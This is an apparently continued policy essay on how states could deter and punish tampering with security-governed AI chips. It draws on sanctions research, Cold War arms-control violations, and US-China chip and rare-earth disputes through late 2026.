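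But refusing renewals works only on chips the violator has not yet broken. The state in the earlier example freed 500 chips a day from a fleet of 100,000. If other states discovered this on day 60 and refused all renewals, it would already have freed 30,000 chips and could free another 15,000 before the last licences expired. The penalty would stop 55,000 chips instead of 100,000, and the workshops could then start freeing those. With a class break, the state might free the whole fleet before the licences expired and lose none of it.

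Tampering therefore shrinks the penalty for tampering. If the attempt either frees every chip or none, the expected loss from licence refusal is

*q*(1 − *p*)*L*

where *L* is the value of the compute lost if every chip stops. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *L* is 10. An attacker with a 20 per cent chance of success expects to lose 4, while one with an 80 per cent chance expects to lose only 1. Licence refusal adds most to deterrence when the hardening is already strong, and very little against a state that is confident in its method.

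### Cloud access

A state's companies may also rent AI chips in foreign data centres, and that access can be cut off as a penalty. The operator holds the chips, so the customer can't physically tamper with them, and the penalty doesn't depend on tamper-resistant hardware. It can also be very fast, because cloud providers already routinely suspend customers' accounts.

The United States moved to restrict this access in November 2026. Under a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from covered chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100s. The rule can apply to chips already installed abroad, according to National Law Review's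 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that data centres already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

A violator could look for a provider outside American influence, rent through a shell company, or divide its work among unconnected data centres. The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill that would have extended its authority.

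The rule affected business plans within days. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that Tencent expected a future generation of its Hunyuan model to take longer, and that Alibaba might scale back its data centre expansion. Companies have an interest in stressing the harm, but bankers also paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

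### Financial and trade sanctions

The United States can exclude foreign banks from the dollar system, and the European Union can do much the same with the euro. Governments can also freeze a violator's reserves, tax its exports or stop buying them. A freeze takes effect at once, while a trade embargo may take months to do its full damage.

A large economy can adapt to sanctions, as Russia's has since 2022. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut major Russian banks off from SWIFT, the network that carries most international payment messages. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the Russian economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year. It shrank by less than 2 per cent and grew the following year, helped by energy sales to China and India and by heavy military spending.

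Financial sanctions could cost a violator much more money than losing some chips would, but the burden would be spread across its whole economy. A determined government could protect its AI project by giving it priority for money, electricity and hardware. The sanctions would then raise *S* without slowing the project, whereas a loss of compute would raise *S* and also slow the project.

### China's dependence at the end of 2026

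ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Nvidia held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times puts Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 55 per cent in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, or 34 per cent of shipments, according to data from the consultancy IDC in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28 per cent.

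The three shares may not cover exactly the same market, but the trend is clear. In the IDC data, Huawei and three other Chinese suppliers accounted for at least 950,000 of roughly 2 million AI chips shipped. Foreign licensing authorities would therefore have no control over nearly half of the new chips in Chinese data centres, unless an agreement also covered Chinese designs.

Chinese chips still lag in quality. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that Huawei's Ascend 950 is roughly half as powerful as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. It also cites a forecast by the research organisation Epoch AI that Huawei will remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030.

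Production is a tighter limit. An estimated 26 per cent of the chips that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes with its 7-nanometre process are usable, compared with 90 per cent at Taiwan's TSMC. The Straits Times reports that SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that some buyers must wait more than a year.

Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in Chinese state media, says that SMIC's capacity rose by about 10 per cent in the year to September 2026. That figure covers all kinds of chips, and a Chinese analyst in the same article calls the most advanced lithography machines a remaining bottleneck. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the lithography market, does not ship its most advanced machines to China but still sells older types there, and it expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026.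 Memory is another weak point. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, has only begun small-scale production of a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory.

Chinese companies also rely on chips they do not own. Foreign data centres supplied about 30 per cent of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms before the November rule. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

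On this evidence, China could survive the loss of foreign chips, though its AI development would slow. A coordinated cutoff of machines, repair parts and memory would be more serious, because it would also limit the Chinese production meant to replace imports.

### Why a cutoff already in force leaves less to threaten

A supply cutoff deters only if compliance preserves the supply. A state that cheats risks losing the difference between what it would receive if it complied and what it could still obtain if it cheated. The invented figures below illustrate this for annual chip imports.

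| Situation | Imports if the state complies | Imports after a violation | Loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open trade | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Strict controls already in force | 200,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Governed chips sold under an agreement | 600,000 | 50,000 | 550,000 |

The strict controls may hurt the state a great deal, but it suffers most of that harm whether or not it cheats. In a 2022 speech that Steinfeld (2025) quotes, Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, called export controls a potential "new strategic asset" that could impose costs on adversaries. Such harm can weaken a rival, but it deters tampering only if the rival can avoid it by leaving the chips alone.

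By December 2026 the United States had already used much of this leverage on China. Nvidia had stopped shipping its H200 chips there, and Beijing was holding up about 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. The new rule had restricted rented capacity. The main remaining threats were restrictions on older chipmaking machines, parts and servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to tighten their controls on chipmaking equipment too.

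Pottinger proposed what he called the "jet-engine strategy", in which the United States and its allies would restrict chipmaking tools and subsystems more than finished chips, so that China kept relying on imports. They could then threaten to stop those imports if China attacked Taiwan. Sellers could use the same approach to support an agreement on governed chips. CNAS has suggested exempting chips with suitable security features from new export restrictions.

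Every delivery also strengthens the buyer, which would keep the chips it had already received if it broke the controls. Sellers could limit this danger by delivering in instalments. A state that received a year's supply of 600,000 chips in January would have no more deliveries to lose that year, but one that received 150,000 each quarter would still have 450,000 chips to lose after the first delivery.

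The buyer would also need assurance that supplies would continue if it complied. Tan Kong Yam, an economist quoted by The Straits Times, concluded that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders".

### Whether strict controls speed up substitution

A target can make itself less vulnerable by building its own industry. Jiho Yoon and colleagues modelled this choice in *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026). As Ansari summarises their results, overly strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while lenient ones allow persistent circumvention. The most effective controls lie between these extremes, with calibrated enforcement and manageable compliance costs for companies.

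A simple example, separate from their model, shows why strictness can backfire. Suppose developing replacements for foreign chips would cost a state 30, and it would lose 100 from a cutoff if it had none. If the replacements prevented the whole loss, developing them would be worthwhile once the state thought a cutoff was more than 30 per cent likely. If the threat applied only to violations, a compliant state might think a cutoff was less likely than that. A ban already in force makes the cutoff certain, and once the state has developed replacements, later threats deter it much less.

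US policy has run into both problems. Nvidia responded to the October 2022 controls by selling China slightly weaker chips, which the Commerce Department judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models (CSIS, 2025). Tighter rules followed, and they have pushed buyers towards Chinese suppliers. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia products and services in 2027 and may move up to half of that to domestic suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money to Chinese chips, including their own designs.

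It is harder to say how much of the substitution the controls caused. Pottinger notes that in 2014, eight years before the main US controls, China was already aiming to meet 70 per cent of its chip demand from domestic production by 2025. More direct evidence comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), which found that US export controls prompted a broad separation of American and Chinese supply chains. This separation does not necessarily make China self-sufficient.

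*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, by contrast, models the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, and concludes that American dominance in semiconductors forces China into difficult trade-offs. Both results can hold over different periods, because a cutoff can cause a shortage now and encourage production that ends it later. In late 2026 the shortage was still severe. Freedom Bunker reports that Chinese factories cannot meet the redirected demand, and that Tencent will probably spend less in total in 2027 than in 2026.

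This supports Pottinger's distinction between chips and chipmaking tools. A ban on chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, while a ban on tools limits what those chipmakers can produce. The tool ban also creates customers for Chinese toolmakers, so it too weakens over time. Pottinger says export controls tend to delay an adversary's acquisition of technology and seldom prevent it.

### What research on sanctions has found

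The best-known data set on economic sanctions comes from Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on two measures, how far the target met the sender's demands and how much sanctions contributed, and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), 34 per cent of 204 observations were successes. The success rate was 51 per cent for modest policy changes and 21 per cent for attempts to disrupt military adventures.

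The political scientist Robert Pape challenged these results in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the second edition and accepted only five:

- In 18 cases, he attributed the outcome to the use of force.
- In eight, he found no evidence that the target had conceded.
- He classified six as trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions.
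- He considered three indeterminate.

By Pape's count, the success rate was therefore about 4 per cent. Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the questions asked. Pape asked whether sanctions could achieve major political goals without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they had made a substantial contribution. The second question is more relevant to chips, because an economic penalty would support hardening and inspections rather than having to deter tampering alone. But Pape's explanation for the failures is a serious warning. He argued that nationalism makes many modern states willing to endure considerable punishment, and that governments can shift the burden onto their opponents or the wider population.

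Both counts also concentrate on sanctions that governments imposed, so they tend to miss cases where the threat alone worked. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) studied cases of American economic pressure that included threats. It found that many targets gave way before sanctions began, and that these targets tended to concede more than those that waited.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) is the study closest to the problem of deterring chip tampering. Miller used a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a data set of US nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that states that depended on the United States became less likely to start a nuclear weapons programme after the late 1970s, when US law made sanctions against states seeking such weapons much more credible.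 Sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way, because the states that started them despite the threat were mostly insulated from American pressure.

If the same pattern applies to governed chips, economic threats will work best before a state has invested in a method of tampering. States must know the penalties in advance, and the penalties must deprive them of something they need. A government that waits to threaten penalties until it discovers a secret tampering workshop will probably face a violator that has already decided to accept the consequences.

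### Russia's chip imports since 2022

Western governments restricted chip exports to Russia soon after it invaded Ukraine, but the trade continued through intermediaries, many of them in China and Hong Kong. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported $2.5 billion of semiconductor products in 2022, up from $1.8 billion in 2021. The school's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024) found that imports of goods critical to Russia's weapons were only 10 per cent below their earlier level in the first ten months of 2023.

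The controls worked partly by raising the prices Russia paid, so these values exaggerate how much it received. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that prices of controlled goods exported from China to Russia rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2023, compared with 9 per cent for exports to other countries. If all prices had risen by 87 per cent, Russia would have received only about half as many goods for 10 per cent less money (0.9 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 0.48).

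Many of the chips in Russian weapons are ordinary commercial products that smugglers can move in small parcels. AI hardware is bulkier, more expensive and easier to trace, but it has reached Russia too. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers there within a few months. Each of these servers can hold eight AI chips, so the shipments could have contained almost 8,900. That would be nearly enough for one of the 10,000-chip projects that Petrie's off-switches are meant to prevent, but far fewer than the 678,000 chips that Nvidia shipped to China in half a year.

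Pressure on intermediaries did have some effect. In December 2023 Washington threatened to sanction foreign banks that served Russia's military industry. Many Chinese banks then delayed or refused payments from Russia, even for ordinary trade. These banks depended on access to the dollar and had little stake in the war, so they resembled the states that Miller found easiest to deter.

### Which findings carry over to a great power

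In most of the cases in Hufbauer's data set, a large economy sanctioned a much smaller one, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about how sanctions between the United States and China would work. Pape observed that governments can protect their priorities by shifting the harm onto the population. A great power can probably do this more easily because it has more resources to redirect.

Drezner's finding about threats applies only partly here. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), he argued that adversaries concede less than allies because they expect further conflicts and fear that conceding now will weaken them later. China would have the same reason to resist a demand about its AI chips, especially if it thought complying would leave it permanently behind.

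Only the economic half of Miller's explanation applies to China. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for both trade and security, and American officials could threaten both. China depends on foreign machines, parts and memory but not on American protection, and its dependence on those supplies may shrink during the years it would take to introduce governed chips.

The Russian case is probably a poor guide to how much a fully isolated China could import. Russia could buy through China, which has the world's largest manufacturing sector, but China would have no intermediary of comparable size. However, China can produce far more at home than Russia can. Leakage would matter less than domestic output if allied governments acted together, and more if any major supplier stayed out.

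A closer precedent for controls on a rival superpower is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) notes that CoCom suffered from mistrust and violations despite very favourable conditions for cooperation. In the 1980s, investigators found that Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. A coalition against China would have to control a much larger volume of trade, and its members' companies earn far more from China than those of CoCom's members earned from the Soviet Union.

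Economic penalties should work better against smaller parties to a chip agreement. A state that imports all its advanced chips, has no chip factories and relies on foreign cloud providers could lose most of its future compute at once. It might also lack the laboratories needed to break the security on its existing chips, so refusing licences would remain largely effective.

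## Whether rival powers would carry out their threats

Even if inspectors prove that a state has tampered with its chips, another government must still decide whether to punish it. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", when most arms control experts were debating how to detect violations. Iklé argued that even a high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can discourage, avoid or absorb the response.

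In an earlier study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), Iklé examined four possible consequences of a violation: the reaction of world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, adds that Iklé thought sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not want to endanger other policies by maintaining sanctions.

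If a violator expects others only to restore the old situation, it gains when nobody notices the violation and loses nothing when somebody does. Iklé described this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose secret tampering is worth 10 to a state and has a 90 per cent chance of detection. If detection leads only to restoration, the state can still expect to gain 1. A further penalty of 1.2 after every detection would turn that into an expected loss. If the chance of detection were only 50 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

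The mildest penalty that Aarne and Petrie consider is a return to the AI race, which is a kind of restoration. It can still deter violations in their model, because both blocs may prefer the agreement to an evenly matched race. It does little to deter a bloc that expects to win. Iklé thought stronger deterrence required states to show that they would accept a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms race.

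### How states make threats believable

Thomas Schelling's solution was for a state to make backing down damaging or impossible, which scholars call tying hands. The *Introduction* to a book on such commitments (Reiter, 2025) describes the main methods. A government can sign a treaty or make a public promise. It can station a few troops where an attack would kill them and create pressure to respond. It can take risks that might get out of control, try to seem irrational, or make its response automatic.

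Public promises make a threat more credible through what the political scientist James Fearon called audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for not carrying it out. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes this from sinking costs, in which a government spends money in advance, for example by mobilising troops, which a bluffing government would be less willing to do.

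States could use these methods to support a chip agreement:

- **Public commitment.** The agreement could list the penalty for each violation, so that a leader who ignored tampering would visibly break a promise.
- **Costs paid in advance.** Governments could pay for alternative suppliers before any violation. This would signal that they were serious and would also make later retaliation less painful.
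- **Automatic triggers.** Expiring operating licences make the penalty the default, so a government doesn't have to order anything.
- **Shared enforcement.** Several governments could control the licences together, so that none had to face the violator alone.

When governments share enforcement, the likelihood of punishment depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose five governments control the licences, and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing to renew them after a violation. If renewal requires all five signatures, one refusal blocks it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 83 per cent. If three signatures are enough, at least three governments have to refuse, and the chance falls to about 16 per cent. But unanimity would let any one government punish a state that had complied, which weakens the assurance that compliance will be respected.

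Reiter argues that governments rarely bind themselves to go to war, because they want to be able to stay out of wars they don't want to fight. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 leaves its members some discretion, and that even the Soviet Perimeter system, often described as a doomsday machine, did not let computers start a nuclear war. Governments prefer to make their threats more believable by spending resources up front, which leaves them free to back down. Reiter limits his argument to commitments to go to war, so an automatic economic penalty is more plausible than automatic sabotage.

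Other scholars think such signals matter less than a state's current situation. The political scientist Daryl Press, quoted in Marquez's *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"* (2014), says that rivals believe a threat if the state has the power to carry it out and an interest in doing so, even if it has bluffed before. Press studied how American and British officials judged Soviet threats between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, yet the officials found its threats increasingly credible.

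If Press is right, states would believe threats over an attempt to free a very large number of chips, because a rival would have an obvious interest in stopping it. They would be less likely to believe threats over a few dozen altered chips, whatever the agreement said. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* qualifies the claim about power and interests with the same selection effect that distorts counts of deterrence cases. A state that tampers despite an obviously strong threat may not stop when others repeat it.

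### Reasons to let a violation pass

A government that has discovered tampering may have good reasons to do nothing. Economic penalties hurt its own companies, as the estimate of $77 billion in lost US semiconductor sales suggests. The violator can retaliate. If both sides have nuclear weapons, any step towards force risks a war that would do far more harm than the original violation.

Disputed evidence makes inaction easier to defend. Suppose a government would gain 10 from punishing a real violation and nothing from punishing an innocent state, and would lose 6 by punishing in either case. It should act only if it is more than 60 per cent sure of the violation. If the violator's threats of retaliation raise the loss to 9, the government has to be more than 90 per cent sure. A violator can therefore protect itself by combining moderate doubt with moderate retaliation, even when neither would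 be enough alone.

Other members of an agreement may have even less reason to act. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's violations of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. He also found that many American allies had come to distrust US evidence after several accusations that Washington could not prove to their satisfaction. Some of this distrust was probably convenient, since disputing evidence is easier than imposing penalties.

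*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four cases in which states broke arms control obligations: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union in the 1980s, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended peacefully with the violation corrected. In the other three, the violator generally cared more about the violation than the enforcers cared about stopping it. Britain and France had tired of enforcing German disarmament by 1927, and Germany exploited their disagreements.

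These cases are a biased sample, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, because a study of violations leaves out every state that the threat of punishment deterred. Most of the violators were also weaker than the states confronting them. Two great powers in an AI race might care equally about a violation, which would make enforcement more likely than it was against Germany, but each would also have far more power to retaliate.

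### Two violations between nuclear powers

The United States has twice accused Moscow of breaking a major nuclear arms treaty, and each time spent years trying to reverse the violation. The first dispute was over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and the second was over a Russian cruise missile.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | Russian cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| US detection | July 1983 | Compliance concern by about 2011 |
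| First raised with Moscow | Later in 1983 | May 2013 |
| Public accusation | January 1984 | July 2014 |
| First major US response | May 1986 | December 2017 |
| Outcome | Moscow agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar | The United States left the treaty in August 2019 |

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty severely limited defences against nuclear missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar in the interior could also help guide defensive missiles. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory.

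The radar's receiver building was 270 feet tall, too large to hide from satellites. Koch and colleagues cite Russian commentators who say the Soviet government expected the United States to find the radar quickly but treat it as a minor technical violation. Building at a lawful site farther north, on frozen ground, would have been more difficult and expensive. Near-certain detection did not deter the Soviet Union because it expected a mild response, as Iklé had warned.

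For several years Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, and said that nobody could judge its purpose before it began operating. They then offered to stop construction if the United States stopped modernising its radars in Greenland and Britain, or to remove the equipment if Washington promised not to leave the ABM Treaty. In 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international space centre.

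Washington refused each offer and insisted on dismantlement, but it imposed few penalties. In May 1986 President Ronald Reagan said that the United States would no longer observe the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. He also continued existing weapons programmes. Neither step specifically addressed the radar. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements a prerequisite for new ones. Nine months later he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Gorbachev, although the radar was still standing.

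The United States then told Moscow that the radar was an obstacle to a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons. Koch and colleagues attribute the eventual success to this sustained pressure and to Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. He wanted new agreements, which the United States could withhold. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted in October 1989 that the radar was a clear violation, and the two countries signed the START treaty on long-range weapons in 1991.

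The United States could tolerate a six-year dispute because the radar was unfinished and would have been only one part of a national missile defence. Tampering with chips could benefit a state much sooner. Washington took about a year and a half after discovering the radar to call it a definite violation, whereas the state in the earlier example needed 200 days to free 100,000 chips.

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001, and Russia later developed a missile that Western governments call the SSC-8. In 2018 the US Director of National Intelligence said that Russia had tested the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types of missile, and at shorter range from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they showed that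 the missile was prohibited.

The United States found it hard to prove that Russia had violated the INF Treaty. War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* pointed out that the intelligence was too sensitive to share. Russia Matters notes that the State Department declared Russia in violation every year from 2014 to 2017. Russia denied this and accused the United States of its own violations. NATO's members did not jointly endorse the American finding until December 2018, more than four years after Washington made it public.

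The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Cheating Is Not New* urged the United States to stay in the treaty and press Russia to comply, as Reagan had done over the radar. In December 2017 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on two Russian companies and began research on an American missile of the banned type, but this time the pressure failed and Russia kept the SSC-8. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched missile about two weeks later.

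This was restoration in Iklé's sense, since both countries regained their freedom to build such missiles. It also suited the United States because China had never been a party to the treaty, and American officials wanted missiles that could counter China's.

Tampering with chips could resemble either case. A registry would make the disappearance of a large cluster as conspicuous as the radar and hard for a state to explain away. A firmware attack that left no physical marks would be more like the missile, because each piece of evidence might have an innocent explanation and the best proof might come from a secret source. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and plan their responses before signing an agreement. For chips, such a plan would need deadlines for handing over suspect devices, so that a state could not finish tampering while the evidence was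 still in dispute.

### Chips and rare earths in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have no agreement on governed chips to enforce, but they have used trade restrictions against each other. Those disputes offer some evidence of how each would react to an economic penalty.

In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Rare earths are metals used in motors, electronics and weapons, and China refines around 90 per cent of the world's supply. In May a shortage of magnets led Ford to close a Chicago car factory for about a week.

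Also in April, the United States told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell China the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July the US government agreed to allow the sales again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over Chinese magnets.

A second confrontation followed that autumn. The United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. China announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, each government suspended its new rule for a year. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. A January 2026 rule allowed officials to approve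 these sales case by case.

China's controls evidently gave it considerable leverage. Within months, Washington had relaxed a chip restriction it had defended on national security grounds. In terms of the earlier calculation, China made punishment more damaging to the United States. An American government that expected the same response to a penalty for tampering would therefore want stronger evidence before imposing one.

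But the United States kept restricting China's access to chips. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict advanced chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and other Southeast Asian countries through which Chinese companies had obtained computing power, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports. Washington and Beijing were still observing their trade truce, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports they had agreed to extend by two months beyond its expiry on 10 November. Washington was also still worried about rare earths. After the September 2026 summit, the two sides were still working to bring rare earth shipments back to suitable levels, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

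These disputes are imperfect evidence of either government's resolve, because neither was punishing a broken chip agreement. An American president might accept more harm to stop China from gaining a decisive lead in AI than to keep the H20 out of Chinese data centres. Still, the disputes suggest that both governments will treat chip restrictions as something to trade. A violator might therefore expect to escape a penalty by offering magnets or lower tariffs.

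They also make assurance harder. China's access to Nvidia's chips changed repeatedly for reasons that had little to do with how Chinese companies used them. Suppose Beijing believed that it had a 60 per cent chance of losing its supply if it tampered and a 40 per cent chance if it complied. Only the 20-point difference would deter it, so the penalty would have to be three times as large as it would if compliance carried no risk. The October truce is more encouraging, because each side suspended a restriction when the other did. An agreement could use similar paired steps, with chip deliveries following successful inspections, though each government would also have to keep other disputes from interrupting the exchange.

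### Chinese suspicion and the Chip Security Act

China has already objected to the idea of controls hidden in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20 chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the regulator cited claims by US experts that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had backdoors.

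American policy gave Beijing some grounds for concern. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that a White House plan called on the government that same month to explore location verification for advanced AI chips. Two months earlier, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

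The original bill required the Commerce and Defense departments to study further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and ways to reduce a chip's performance. Officials could have made such features compulsory within two years. CSIS says the draft avoided language suggesting a mandatory kill switch and barred features that would weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Critics objected that major design changes usually take two to three years and a state could fake the location signals.

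Cost was probably not the main obstacle. CSIS estimates that the firmware update for Nvidia would cost under $1 million and that a global network of 100 to 500 servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It worries more that foreign customers would distrust American chips. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, all friendly to the United States, have reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter, partly because they fear the United States could control it through its software.

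The bill moved slowly at first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Pressure grew in November after news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a woman whom US intelligence reportedly considered a Chinese spy. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded. By then the Senate had added the bill to its version of the annual defence act, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). The administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them.

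Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last senator whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include all three in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law. An expert quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) thought Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it because he wanted its military spending.

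A year earlier, Congress had left a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The act would have given American companies the first chance to buy advanced chips. Companies that profit from Chinese buyers would have the same reason to oppose a penalty for tampering. Nvidia has since become more accommodating. The Standard reports that the company will require certain foreign cloud providers to use its location-tracking technology.

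The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, which could make it harder for future administrations to relax them. This would limit a president's options, which Schelling argued can make a threat more credible. Beijing would have more reason to expect restrictions to last, but also to doubt that a president could lift them in return for compliance. A chip agreement would therefore need Congress to commit to lifting restrictions if China complied, as well as to penalizing violations.

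The Chip Security Act has a similar problem. It could help the United States notice tampering, but manufacturers would report to the Commerce Department, and China could not check their findings. If the United States then accused China of a violation, China could reject the evidence as coming from an American surveillance system. It would be harder for China to dismiss evidence from inspectors both governments had approved.

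### The AI dialogue

The two governments now have a place to discuss some of these problems. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments promised another exchange by or in November, according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

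In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had established the AI dialogue with China and that the two countries were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, adds that he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

The planned US-China channel is meant for accidents and attacks involving AI, such as an autonomous agent breaking into a foreign website. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to disclose to each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries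 allowed.

None of the announced terms covers chip inspections or penalties. The dialogue could still become a forum for compliance disputes, as the Standing Consultative Commission was for the ABM Treaty, but such a forum may not resolve them. American officials raised the Krasnoyarsk radar at the commission in 1983 without success, and only years of talks between ministers and presidents settled the dispute.

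A working channel between the two governments could reduce the risk of punishing an innocent state. If a large group of chips stopped reporting after a power failure, the owner's government could quickly explain why and invite inspectors to check. It would also have less excuse for a long silence. Both benefits depend on the governments answering each other's calls, but require little trust between them.

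### Whether China could punish the United States

An agreement that restricted both countries would also need a penalty for American tampering. This might be easier to detect than Chinese tampering in some ways, since American journalists, courts and whistleblowers can expose government secrets. But American companies design most of the leading chips, and they know the weaknesses of their own products best. If one of them secretly helped the US government bypass the controls, Chinese inspectors might have little chance of noticing.

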